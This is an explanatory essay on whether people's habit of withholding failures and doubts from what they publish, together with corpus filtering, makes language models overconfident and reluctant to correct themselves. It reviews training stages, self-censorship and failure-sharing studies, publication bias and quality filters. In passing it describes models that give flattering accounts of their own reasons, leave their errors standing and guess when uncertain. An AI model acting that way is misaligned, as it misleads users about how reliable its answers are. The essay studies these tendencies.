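# What People Choose Not to Post and How It Shapes Language Model Dispositions

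## The claim, and how web text becomes a model's behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text, which it learns to do from an enormous amount of existing writing, most of it from the web. That writing reflects only some of what people do and think. People are usually thought to publish successes and confident claims more readily than failures and private doubts. Several researchers and writers have suggested that models absorb this selection bias. If so, it could help explain why a model sounds surer than it should, seldom takes back what it has written, or gives a flattering account of its own reasons.

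Mathematics gives an unusually clear example of this selection, because in one case the work that is usually discarded survived. In early 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that in noughts and crosses with enough dimensions, a player who keeps marking squares cannot avoid making a line. Over several weeks more than two dozen people contributed 800 substantive comments, some 170,000 words, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009). The resulting paper, *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009), carries a collective pseudonym and reads like any other mathematics paper, with definitions and lemmas leading to a proof. According to its introduction, mathematicians usually prove results in private and present them "in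 a finished form", whereas here the comments preserve "a record of the entire thought process".

Gowers thought this might be the first full account of how someone solved a serious research problem, "complete with false starts, dead ends, etcetera" (quoted in Scientific American's *Project Polymath*, 2010). He also said that failed attempts are normal, and that a mathematician can follow a line of reasoning for weeks or months before it turns out to be a blind alley. Someone who read only the paper would learn why the theorem is true, but almost nothing about how often good mathematicians had the wrong idea or how they noticed. Most papers have no other record of the work behind them. *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch, describes weeks of work on a theorem, but "only the last day's work gets written up".

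### How a model learns from text

Software cuts a text into tokens before a model can use it. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each one has a number in a fixed list. *A blind spot for large language models* (2023) points out that ChatGPT receives the user's words as numbers, without the shapes of the letters.

Training consists of a guessing exercise that a computer repeats an enormous number of times. The model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure checks this against the token that really came next, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to make that token a little more probable. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, write the quantity to minimise in the standard way:

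loss = − Σ log p(next token | all tokens so far),

averaged over the training text. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. If it gave the token one chance in a hundred, the token adds about 4.6. Over a large body of text, the way to get the lowest loss is to make the probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in journal articles the words "we first tried" lead to an account of failure 2% of the time. A model's best prediction after those words in a journal article is then a 2% chance of failure, even if most first tries in real laboratories fail. Researchers call the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it reporting bias. But the prediction depends on all the preceding text, so the same model might put the chance of failure at 60% after the same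 words on a programmers' help forum, where people come because something has broken. How a model writes therefore depends on the kind of document it is in effect continuing, not only on how rare failures are in the whole body of text.

Developers call this first stage pretraining, the body of text the pretraining corpus, and the result a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect and filter the text, and pretraining then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) stress that to predict the next post in a forum argument, a model has to represent the people arguing, including their goals, styles and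 dispositions. They compare a base model to an author with a large cast of characters.

Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example responses to requests. The model is still learning to predict text, but from a far smaller and more selective body of it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alpaca, an early collection, has 52,000 prompts and on the order of 10 million tokens, while the more recent OpenThoughts 3 has on the order of 10 billion tokens. Models now write many of these examples.

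In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses instead of copying examples. Each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score can come from human raters, who compare outputs so that the model learns to produce what they prefer, as Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* explains. It can also come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or a piece of code runs. The *International AI Safety Report* calls training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines one of the characters the model can play, the Assistant. In their view, each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given that response.

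A disposition, here, is a stable tendency of a model to respond in a certain way, such as hedging, persisting or admitting error. A confident tone counts as a disposition if it appears across thousands of answers, right and wrong alike, but not if it appears in only one wrong answer. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model attaches 70% confidence to a thousand answers and about 700 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Plus' *Talking about truth ChatGPT* describes a doctor who asks a model for a second opinion. The doctor would feel reassured if the model were 99% confident and would ask human experts if it were 65% confident, so even a model that is often wrong can be useful if it is well calibrated.

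### Who has made the claim

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng gave the shortest version of the claim in a letter to readers, *Large language models like ChatGPT need a way to express different degrees of confidence*. He wrote that much text on the internet has an authoritative style, "hopefully because the authors know what they're talking about", and that models have learned to mimic it. They keep the style even when they get the facts wrong. Ng's claim is about tone, and he doesn't say whether the writers had doubts they kept to themselves.

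In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, offered to buy some of this missing text. It set aside $1.2 million for transcripts of text adventure games in which the author also wrote down the thinking behind each passage (MIRI, 2021). Authors could mark the moments when a story had "no obvious way forward" and they had to back up. MIRI roughly estimated that a transcript of a thousand steps would take two months of a skilled author's work. It wanted to train models to produce visible thoughts so that they would be easier to understand. In the announcement, MIRI did not claim that existing models were overconfident or stubborn because they lacked such text. It closed the project in 2024.

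Xiang and colleagues give the most exact statement, in January 2025. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on for ever. Can one choose the start so that every point serves as pivot infinitely often? The solution fits in a few sentences and begins with a line that splits the points roughly in half. Yet only a handful of the 600 or so contestants found it. Most tried standard tools, such as the convex hull (the outline of the outermost points), and got nowhere. Xiang and colleagues write the real process as

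q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a),

where q is the question, the z's are thoughts that nobody writes down, the s's are the steps of the published solution and a is the answer. The corpus contains q, the s's and a. The windmill solution is all over the internet, they note, with little or no discussion of why the convex hull fails. In their words, "textbooks contain advanced proofs but not the full thought process".

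That argument concerns ability. A model that has seen only the s's will struggle to find them on a hard problem, because the opening step makes sense only to someone who already has the whole solution. Xiang and colleagues do not claim to show whether the same gap also disposes a model to persist with a bad approach. They also argue that OpenAI's o1 models carry out this kind of search, which suggests later training can supply some of what the corpus lacks.

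The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist comes closest to a claim about dispositions, in *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. During pretraining, all text comes from outside the model, so any sentence may carry new information about the world, and the model learns to use it to predict what follows. Post-training then steers the model towards the writing of an ideal expert. When such a model makes something up, it treats the invention as information from a reliable source and continues from there. It is unlikely to write that it was just wrong, because an ideal expert would have known the right answer. A reader commented on the post that good, informative text "rarely corrects itself", that post-training locates that part of the corpus, and that models therefore rarely correct themselves. This summary is very close to the claim at issue here.

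A researcher interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Large language models just want to be liked* similarly suggests that models describe themselves favourably on personality questionnaires because they have "just implicitly learned" a human habit.

### The claim as four links

None of these statements follows the whole route from a person who decides what to publish to an assistant that answers a question. The claim that does so has four links:

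1. Withholding: people leave errors, abandoned plans, private doubts and unflattering motives out of what they publish.
2. Scarcity: these things are therefore rare in the pretraining corpus.
3. Learning: a base model trained on that corpus acquires the resulting pattern as a disposition.
4. Survival: the disposition lasts through post-training.

Any link can fail while the others hold. If each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. Seeing the behaviour in a finished assistant is only weak evidence for the chain, because other causes could produce it.

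The best evidence for withholding comes from comparing private and public records of the same piece of work, as the Polymath comments allow. The Irish Times' *The lost art of admitting what you don't know* (2025) describes an everyday sign of it, the "ABC" that many media courses teach for questions people cannot answer: acknowledge the question, bridge to safer ground, and communicate the message they had prepared. The link would weaken if private and public records matched. It would also need restating if the missing text never existed. *Learning the Mathematical Process* suggests that most breakthroughs happen inside people's heads and that mathematicians can rarely explain them afterwards. The gap in the record would then be real, but self-presentation, choosing what to show others in order to control their impression, would not have caused it.

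Withholding something does not necessarily make it scarce in web text. People who hide a mistake in a journal article may describe it freely on an anonymous forum, and a web crawler collects both. The Polymath comments, for example, are on the open web. The link between withholding and scarcity would be supported if admissions and reversals were rare in a real corpus relative to an independent estimate of how often people err and change course. A high count would undermine it. A count that was high in the raw web text but low after filtering would also undermine it, because the developers' quality filters would then have caused the scarcity.

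The cleanest test of the learning link would be to train two models on corpora that differ only in how much of this material they contain, and compare the results. Examining existing base models is easier. A base model that is well calibrated, or that readily writes a retraction wherever one would fit the context, would count against the link. False statements from a base model prove little either way, because they need not be imitations of overconfident people. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that pretraining would lead a model to generate errors even if its corpus contained none. Corpora now also include a great deal of writing about how chatbots behave, and *LLMs roleplay characters* mentions some evidence that models act in line with it, so a model could pick up overconfidence from descriptions of earlier models.

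Testing whether a disposition survives post-training requires comparing the same model before and after each stage. If the assistant has a disposition that the base model lacks, it may still come from the corpus, as nostalgebraist's argument shows. A base model can write as a hesitant student or as an unerring professor, and post-training may select the professor. The assistant would then inherit its reluctance to retract from the way professors write in the corpus, even though the base model showed no such reluctance across all the characters it can write as. To settle the matter, researchers could change the corpus, keep the post-training fixed, and see whether the assistant changes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run a related kind of test, in which it trains a model on documents meant to instil a trait, applies reinforcement learning, and checks whether the trait is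 still there.

### Rival explanations

Four other explanations locate the cause mainly after pretraining.

- The example answers in supervised fine-tuning contain no mistakes, so the model never sees an assistant catch one. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) connects a scarcity of correction markers, words such as "wait" that often introduce a revision, with a self-correction blind spot, in which a model leaves standing an error of its own that it would fix in a user's text.
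- Human raters may prefer the more confident of two answers, in which case reinforcement learning makes confidence more probable whether or not the answer is right.
- Tests reward guessing: *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes that most mainstream evaluations do so, much as an exam does when a blank earns nothing and a lucky guess earns a mark.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards pays for a finished task, so a model that sensibly stops and reports failure may earn no more than one that blunders on.

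The last three would operate even if people published every doubt they had. If they cause overconfidence or stubbornness, these traits should grow with the training that rewards them, and changing what raters, tests or checkers reward should reduce them without any change to the corpus.

The explanation from example answers is harder to separate from the original claim. If people write the examples, they are likely to tidy them up as they would a paper, so the same habit reaches the model more directly. If an earlier model writes them, its dispositions pass to the next one, whatever their source. nostalgebraist adds a reason unrelated to self-presentation. An annotator who knows the truth can write a correct answer, but to write "I don't know" in the right places, they also need to know what the model knows, which is hard to find out.

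## What people leave out of what they publish

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) that people present themselves differently in different company. A teacher can be stern in class and silly at home without the pupils ever seeing the silliness. Keeping audiences separate is harder on the web, where a single post can reach colleagues, relatives and old school friends at once. According to research that Das and Kramer (2013) review in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, some people respond by sharing only what would suit all of these groups. If many people do this, published text will lack whatever would embarrass its author in front of any one group.

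### Posts that people typed and dropped

Das and Kramer could look for this behaviour directly because they did their study inside Facebook. For 17 days in July 2012, the site recorded each time a user typed at least five characters into the box for a new post or comment. If the user had not posted the text within ten minutes, the researchers counted it as self-censored. They never saw the text itself. Their analysis covers 3.9 million users in the United States and Britain.

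Of these users, 71% abandoned at least one post or comment. Overall, users abandoned 33% of the posts and 13% of the comments they began. Das and Kramer suspect that these figures are too high because the measure is rough. For example, it counts someone who went to answer the door and forgot about a post the same way as someone who decided against posting it.

How much users held back correlated mainly with who they thought would read the post. People who comment are replying to others who are already talking, whereas almost anyone in a user's friend list may read a status update. Users dropped 34% of their status updates but only 25% of the posts they began on a friend's page. They also dropped more if their friends fell into many separate circles, which fits Goffman's account. But they dropped posts to groups most often (38%), although they know fairly well who belongs to a group. Das and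 Kramer suggest that people doubted whether such posts were relevant enough. They also warn that these are all correlations. For instance, people who hold back more may come across as more likeable and so gain a wider range of friends.

The study shows that people withhold a great deal, but it doesn't show which kinds of posts they withhold. Reporting bias arises only if they withhold some kinds more than others. If people dropped a third of their posts regardless of subject, the web would be smaller but have the same mix of successes and failures.

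The best clue to what people leave out comes from an earlier diary study by Sleeper and colleagues, which Das and Kramer summarise. Eighteen Facebook users recorded things they thought about posting but didn't. Some wanted to avoid arguments, some didn't want to offend or bore people, and some found it too awkward to post from a phone. Others felt that the post didn't fit the way they presented themselves, which Das and Kramer call perhaps the most common reason. The first two reasons could easily work against the claim about language models. For example, someone who deletes a draft of a political rant to keep the peace is keeping a confident claim off the web rather than an expression of doubt.

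### Failures that cost nothing to admit

The obvious reason to hide a failure is to protect one's image. In *Hidden failures* (2020), Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach asked whether people still hide failures when their image is little at stake. They ran five studies with 11 samples and 1,238 people.

Their main tool was a game with three closed boxes. One box wins 80 cents, one wins 20 cents and one loses 1 cent. Players know the amounts but not which box holds which. The researchers rigged the game so that every player opened the 20-cent box and the losing box. The player could then tell the next player where one of those two boxes was, to help that person win as much as possible. The two tips compare as follows:

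- If the next player knows where the losing box is, they can avoid it and pick one of the other two. They win 20 or 80 cents, which is 50 cents on average.
- If the next player knows where the 20-cent box is, they can take the 20 cents. Or they can gamble on the other two boxes, which gives 39.5 cents on average and an even chance of losing a cent.

The tip about the losing box is better whether the next player is cautious or bold, because the worst result with it is 20 cents. Even so, 41% of the 98 players gave the tip about the winning box. The share was 44% in a version that gave players a reason to be useful by telling them that the next player would later help them. In another version, people chose which tip they would like to receive before playing, and 32% chose the one about the winning box. They had nobody to impress, so at least some of the preference for the winning box must be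 a mistake about which information is useful.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach call these results undersharing because they compare them with everyone sharing the loss. But most people shared the loss in every three-box version, and a majority shared the win only when there were four boxes. In one four-box game, where the boxes won 80 or 20 cents or lost 1 or 2 cents, 64% shared the win. A player who knew where the 1-cent loss was and avoided it would win 32.67 cents on average, more than the certain 20 cents or the 25.67-cent average from switching away from the 20-cent box. But that player would also have a one-in-three chance of hitting the other losing box, so a cautious person could reasonably prefer to share the location of the certain 20 cents. The box game therefore shows that a large minority overlooks what a failure can teach, but not that people generally hide failures.

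A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Students at a community college guessed the meanings of symbols in an invented ancient script, and each question had two possible answers. They learned that they had got all three questions in one set wrong, which revealed the right answers. They got no feedback on the other set. When asked which set they could usefully tell other students about, 70% chose the one without feedback. In an online repeat, 72% did so, but when participants saw an on-screen hint that the right answer must be the one they had not picked, 76% chose the set they had failed. A hint about logic should not have made so much difference if hurt pride had been the main obstacle.

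The pattern also appeared with failures from real jobs. Fifty-seven schoolteachers each wrote about a recent failure and a recent success at work, then chose one to share with teachers at other schools. Although everything was anonymous, 68% chose the success. In another study, 200 people recalled a time when they had either managed or failed to concentrate at work. On a seven-point scale, those who recalled a failure were 0.93 points more reluctant to share it than those who recalled a success. A belief that the experience had taught them nothing statistically accounted for about 0.74 points of this difference, and hurt self-esteem for about 0.21. Another 200 people were reluctant even to have a failure shown back to them later.

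These last results are ambiguous, because people who would rather not think about a failure may find it convenient to say they learned nothing from it. In a review, *You think failure is hard*, the same two psychologists argue that people look away from their failures to protect their egos and that the information in a failure is harder to extract. These causes probably reinforce each other. But the finding about teachers matters most for the claim about language models, because it shows that anonymity alone does not lead people to share their failures.

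### Comparing what happens with what people report

To measure reporting bias directly, a researcher needs to know how often something fails and how often people report the failure. In *The Failure Gap*, Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both across more than 30 areas of life, including crime, health care, education and romantic relationships.

The researchers first asked participants to estimate how often things go wrong, then compared the answers with official statistics. Sometimes they asked about successes instead, to make sure that people were not just giving low numbers to every question, according to Kara-Yakoubian's *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* (2026). *Mind the Failure Gap*, a newsletter article about the research, reports that the true failure rate averaged about 61% and the estimate about 41%. For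 example, people thought that American airport security misses 14% of weapons, when the true figure is nearer 70%, and that 35% of students fail to graduate from college on time, when the true figure is 64%. They also thought that National Hockey League teams lose 44% of their games, according to Ritholtz's *The Failure Gap* (2026), when the true figure is 50% because every game has one winner and one loser.

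The researchers also looked at what people publish, because low estimates do not show that anybody withheld anything. They searched about 2.4 million news articles and compared how often these mentioned failures and successes in the same areas of life. They made similar comparisons for social media and customer reviews. All three under-represented failures relative to how often they happen. Common painkillers give no meaningful relief to about half of the people who take them, yet fewer than 4% of reviews on large shopping sites give them under four stars. Ritholtz reports that people's estimate of how often one such painkiller fails dropped from 30% to 7% after they read glowing reviews of it.

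The painkiller reviews illustrate reporting bias better than self-presentation, because few people would be ashamed that a pill did not work for them. Somebody who gets no relief may buy a different brand and never review the first one, so the reviews come mainly from satisfied repeat customers. Other failures on the list, such as a closed restaurant, are public knowledge, and journalists may ignore them because they are ordinary. Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues do argue for a link with image. As quoted in a coaching newsletter's post on *The Failure Gap*, they say that the people closest to a failure know most about it but also tend to have the strongest motive not to share it. That seems right for a botched operation or a failed product launch, where outsiders depend on the people responsible for any account of what happened.

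One result suggests that the bias depends on social norms. After the #MeToo movement made it more acceptable to talk about sexual harassment and abuse, people overestimated rather than underestimated how common sexual misconduct is. The same participants still underestimated how many women have heart disease or cancer. A web text archive spanning both periods would therefore contain two different biases about sexual misconduct.

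#### Feelings

Private doubts and unflattering motives are hard to count because no official statistics exist for them. The closest evidence concerns unhappiness. Jordan, Monin and colleagues (2011), in *Misery has more company than people think*, found that students' bad experiences were more private than their good ones, and that students more often tried to suppress the feelings that came with the bad ones. A second group of 80 students reported how often they had had such experiences in the past two weeks and guessed how often their peers had. They underestimated their peers' bad experiences by 17% on average and overestimated the good ones by 5.6%, according to Jarrett (2011), in *Other people may experience more misery than you realise*.

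Even people close to the students made the same error. More than 200 students kept weekly blogs about their emotions for a term and rated what they had felt. Their close friends and partners guessed too little negative emotion and too much positive emotion, and this error tended to be larger the more a student suppressed bad feelings. These studies covered only students and measured emotion rather than doubt. A person who is unsure of a claim may have no strong feeling about it. The studies make it plausible that people also hide doubts, but they do not test this.

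#### Scientific results

Science offers the clearest case, because some journals have changed how they decide what to publish. Editors ordinarily see a study's results before deciding whether to publish it. For a registered report, the journal reviews the plan and makes that decision before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports and found that the first hypothesis held up in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

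The 96% figure would be suspicious even without the comparison. As Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology*, most psychology studies have low statistical power, which means they use too few participants to detect a real effect reliably. If a typical study has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, only about half of studies should succeed even if every hypothesis is true. Some negative results must be going unpublished or being turned into positive ones before publication.

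The size of the gap is less certain. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, which would lower the success rate even if no one hid any results. *Preregistration in practice* summarises other comparisons, which found smaller gaps between ordinary studies and studies whose plans were registered beforehand. In one, 79% of ordinary studies had positive results, against 64% of preregistered ones. In another, the figures were 66% and 48%. These comparisons covered more than registered reports, since researchers can register a plan without a journal promising to publish the result.

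According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. If half of all trials succeed, about two-thirds of the published ones will be successes. Anyone who learns about antidepressants only from published trials will overrate the drugs, even if every trial is reported honestly.

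Published papers can also be incomplete. *Underreporting in psychology experiments* examines experiments from a grant programme that makes all its questionnaires and data public, so readers can compare what the researchers did with what they wrote. About 40% of the resulting papers left out part of what the researchers had done. The authors are not necessarily to blame for what goes missing. *Study preregistration* leaves open whether researchers submit fewer negative results or reviewers and editors judge such results more harshly. These explanations can be hard to separate, because an author who expects a rejection may not bother to write the paper.

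### Where people do admit things

People nonetheless publish a lot about failure online. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach mention that a Google search for "success" finds 1.28 billion results and one for "failure" finds 553 million. They also count about 596,000 articles on success and 370,000 on failure in the *New York Times* since 1851, a ratio of only 1.6 to one. These counts are crude, since "failure" also appears in articles about heart disease and many people describe a disaster without using the word.

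Much of this writing comes from places where nobody knows the author's name. On Reddit, for example, people can open a throwaway account for a single confession. There are forums for people who drink too much, have lost their savings, or regret having children. If people stay quiet on Facebook because of who might be reading, an anonymous forum removes most of the reason. The participants in Sleeper's diary study would have held back as much as 50% less if they could easily have chosen who saw each post. Something that a person deletes from Facebook may therefore end up on an anonymous forum.

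Support forums also reward honesty in a way that Facebook does not. Nobody can get useful advice about a debt without saying roughly how large it is. Similarly, a programmer who wants to know why a program crashes has to show the broken code and list what they have already tried. Such questions are about as close as ordinary web text comes to the failed attempts that mathematicians leave out of their papers. People write them in enormous numbers, often while they are stuck.

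Memoirs go further in one respect, because their writers admit to affairs, addictions and bankruptcies under their own names. But they usually do so years later, when the admission can no longer do them much harm. Publishers also prefer lives that turned out well, so a failure in a memoir often comes before a success, which could mislead readers. Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn't Romanticize Failure* (2024) reports that, across seven studies, people overestimated the chance that someone who had failed would go on to succeed, for example after failing a licensing exam. The studies do not establish that memoirs cause this mistake, but reading many of them would probably not correct it.

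Fiction is another outlet for what people leave out. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people value tragedy partly because it shows them the miseries that others keep private. Many characters in novels doubt themselves, deceive themselves and act from low motives, and the author can describe them without losing face.

Other people's failures are easier still to write about. Customers complain about hotels, voters complain about governments, and the news has a reputation for preferring disasters. That reputation seems to conflict with the finding that failures are under-represented in the news. Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *Supplemental Appendix for What is Newsworthy?*, help explain how both can be true. They studied American evening television news from 1968 to 2013 and measured how far each event departed from what viewers would have expected. Much or all of the broadcasts' apparent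 bias towards bad news about unemployment disappeared once the researchers accounted for how surprising the figures were.

On this view, reporters cover what is surprising, so they report plane crashes but rarely failures that are too common to surprise anyone, such as a student dropping out of college. They also tend to describe failures from the outside, giving the number of passengers and the cost of the damage more often than the thinking that made the mistake seem like a good idea to the engineer.

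### Which admissions are scarce

One way to reconcile all this is to suppose that people avoid one particular combination. They will admit a failure of their own, or put their name to an account of failure, or write while the failure is still going on, but they seldom do all three at once. The main kinds of writing about failure typically look like this:

| Kind of text | Whose failure | Is the person who failed named? | When people write it |
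|---|---|---|---|
| Confession or support forum | The writer's | Rarely | Often during the trouble |
| Programmer's request for help | The writer's | Often only by a pseudonym | While stuck |
| Memoir | The writer's | Yes | Years later |
| News report | Someone else's | Often | Within hours or days |
| Complaint or bad review | A seller's or an institution's | Usually | Soon afterwards |
| Paper with a negative result | The writer's | Yes | After the study ends |

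The pattern mostly holds, but the Polymath project is an exception. Mathematicians there, many using their real names, wrote about their own false starts as they happened. Registered reports are a partial exception. They are signed, and more than half of those in Scheel's sample report that the main prediction failed. Neither case carried the usual penalty. Timothy Gowers had invited half-formed ideas, so nobody looked foolish for posting one, and the journals had agreed to publish the reports whatever the result. Signed, timely admissions of one's own errors are therefore scarce mainly where the author has something to lose by them. This is true of much professional writing, including most company announcements and job applications.

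The experiments on hidden failures suggest that people also leave out many failures because they seem too dull to mention, which has little to do with shame. Somebody might open a throwaway account to confess to an affair, but hardly anyone opens one to report spending a day on a formula that turned out to be useless. Most of the teachers, and a large minority of the players in the three-box game, passed on the success even though they were anonymous, apparently because they thought it would be more useful to others. So anonymous forums probably supply much of the guilt and misery that people leave out elsewhere, but much less of the routine error. Requests for technical help supply some of those errors, but only from people who got stuck badly enough to ask.

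This remains a conjecture. The natural test would be to compare what the same person writes under their own name and anonymously, but neither the Facebook study nor the experiments did this. They also did not count admissions across the kinds of text in the table. And the way web pages are collected for training and then filtered for quality may favour some of these kinds over others.

It also matters whether the missing text ever existed, because text that exists can come to light if the rules change, as the grant programme's questionnaires did. The Facebook users had typed their posts before they dropped them, and the teachers had written out their failures in full before most of them chose to send the success instead. A trial that never reaches a journal still leaves data and usually some kind of report.

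Other failures are never written down. Das and Kramer's figures exclude anything people decided against posting before they had typed five characters. People who avoid thinking about a failure do not write about it even for themselves. Many others do not post. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, describes research on political discussion in which a tiny, very active minority writes most of the content while most users only read. The silent users may well be less sure of their opinions than the people who post all day, and if so, their silence would make the written record sound more certain than the public is. But they are not necessarily hiding anything, and they have no drafts to release.

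Most doubt is probably never written down. A writer who wonders for a minute whether a sentence is true, and then decides that it is, usually records only the sentence, whereas a failed experiment at least leaves a result.

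## What collecting and filtering web text does to admissions of error and doubt

Even when people write about a mistake or a doubt online, the text may not reach a training corpus. Developers discard most of the pages they collect, so a corpus could contain few admissions even if the web has many.

Many admissions never reach a public page. A crawler, the program that collects web text, follows links between public pages, so it misses private messages, closed groups and drafts, including the posts that Facebook users typed but never posted. It also misses speech that nobody transcribes, such as a researcher telling a colleague over lunch that an experiment isn't working. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by format and found that transcripts of interviews, lectures, court hearings and other speech made up 2.5%. Most of that is speech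 meant for an audience.

### From the web to a corpus

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data along with its models, and its report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives document counts for most steps. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and cut them down as follows:

1. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents.
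2. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion.
3. Removing near-copies left 9.8 billion.
4. Deleting long passages that also occurred elsewhere left 9.7 billion.
5. The developers then sorted the pages by topic and estimated quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best.

A little over three billion of these web documents, about one in 80, ended up in the final mix. They supply roughly three-quarters of its 5.93 trillion tokens. The rest is mainly academic PDFs and computer code.

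Even removing duplicates can affect admissions of error. When the developers found a group of near-identical pages, they kept the one crawled most recently. If a newspaper had fixed an error between two crawls, the corpus would tend to keep only the corrected page, with no sign of the mistake unless the newspaper had added a note about the correction.

Filters for offensive content are a bigger risk. Some developers delete any page that contains a word from a banned list. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that this disproportionately removes writing by and about minorities. It would also remove a frank account of a divorce if the account contained one banned obscenity.

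To remove private material from its PDFs, the Allen Institute looked for documents that connect a named person with details such as their health or employment, then asked whether that type of document was "intended for public dissemination". A conference paper that names its authors' employers passes this test, but a bank statement doesn't. The test removed only 4.9% of the PDFs, but it relies on the same distinction people make when they decide what to publish. A signed internal memo about what went wrong with a project might fail, while the polished paper about the project would pass.

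### How a quality filter scores a page

Many developers then rank the remaining pages with a classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers choose a small reference set of text they consider good, such as Wikipedia. They convert each document into a list of numbers that summarises its content and style, and train a classifier to tell reference documents from ordinary crawled ones. The classifier then scores every crawled page from 0 to 1, estimating the chance that it came from the reference set. Developers keep the top-scoring share, perhaps a tenth.

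For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds, the score of a page x is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is how probable such a page is in the reference set and p_web(x) is how probable it is in the crawl. If a kind of page is three times as common in the crawl as in the reference set, it scores 0.25. If it is three times as common in the reference set, it scores 0.75. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a page is true. Encyclopaedia articles do not contain their authors' confessions, so a page that consists mostly of confession will score badly against an encyclopaedia, however thoughtful it is. A single admission in a long technical article should make little difference, because the classifier scores the page as a whole.

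Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtering of this kind improved models' answers to exam-style questions. But strict filtering often made the models worse at predicting the reference text, because the formula gives pages higher scores for being unlike the ordinary web as well as for being like the reference set. They conclude that the score measures something close to similarity of style or subject.

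### Whose writing scores well

OpenAI used a filter like this for GPT-3, released in 2020. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using a reference set of Wikipedia, books, and web pages popular on Reddit. They ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They chose school newspapers because they could match each school to census data about its area.

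Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher on average. Each effect was small. The average score was about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Together, school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Among 10,000 opinion pieces, the filter scored those that used "I", "we" or "you" about 5 points lower than otherwise similar pieces. It is hard to admit a mistake without writing "I" or "we", so the filter probably put admissions at a slight disadvantage. Doubling the length of a piece added about 9 points. Subject mattered far more, with pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points above pieces about food.

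Gururangan and colleagues also scored 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored almost 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. The travel question tends to draw out personal experiences, but the questions also differ in subject, so personal style may explain only part of the gap. An essay's score depended much more on its question than on the grade examiners gave it. The filter also gave similar scores to news articles from reliable and unreliable outlets, so it did not select for accuracy.

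Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), however, found in *AboutMe* that filters generally favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages. They had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors. They tested six quality filters and four language detectors on pages from 10.3 million websites, and used each site's "about" page to work out who ran it. One widely used set of simple rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many belonged to shops, whereas people writing about their own lives usually write in sentences.

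Some filters trained on reference texts scored personal writing lower than other pages. When Lucy and colleagues used a filter trained on pages that Wikipedia cites to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed 21% of the pages from a group of sites about blogging. GPT-3's developers sampled pages according to their scores instead of using a strict cut-off, so some low-scoring pages got in.

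### What recent filters keep

Two newer filters show how much depends on the choice of reference. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model learned to copy the ratings. The DCLM filter's good examples, according to *Gaperon* (2025), are synthetic instructions and high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Wettig and colleagues used each filter to pick about 30 billion tokens from their 200 billion and compared the results:

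| Kind of page | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Essays, memoirs and other professional non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Fiction, poems and lyrics | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
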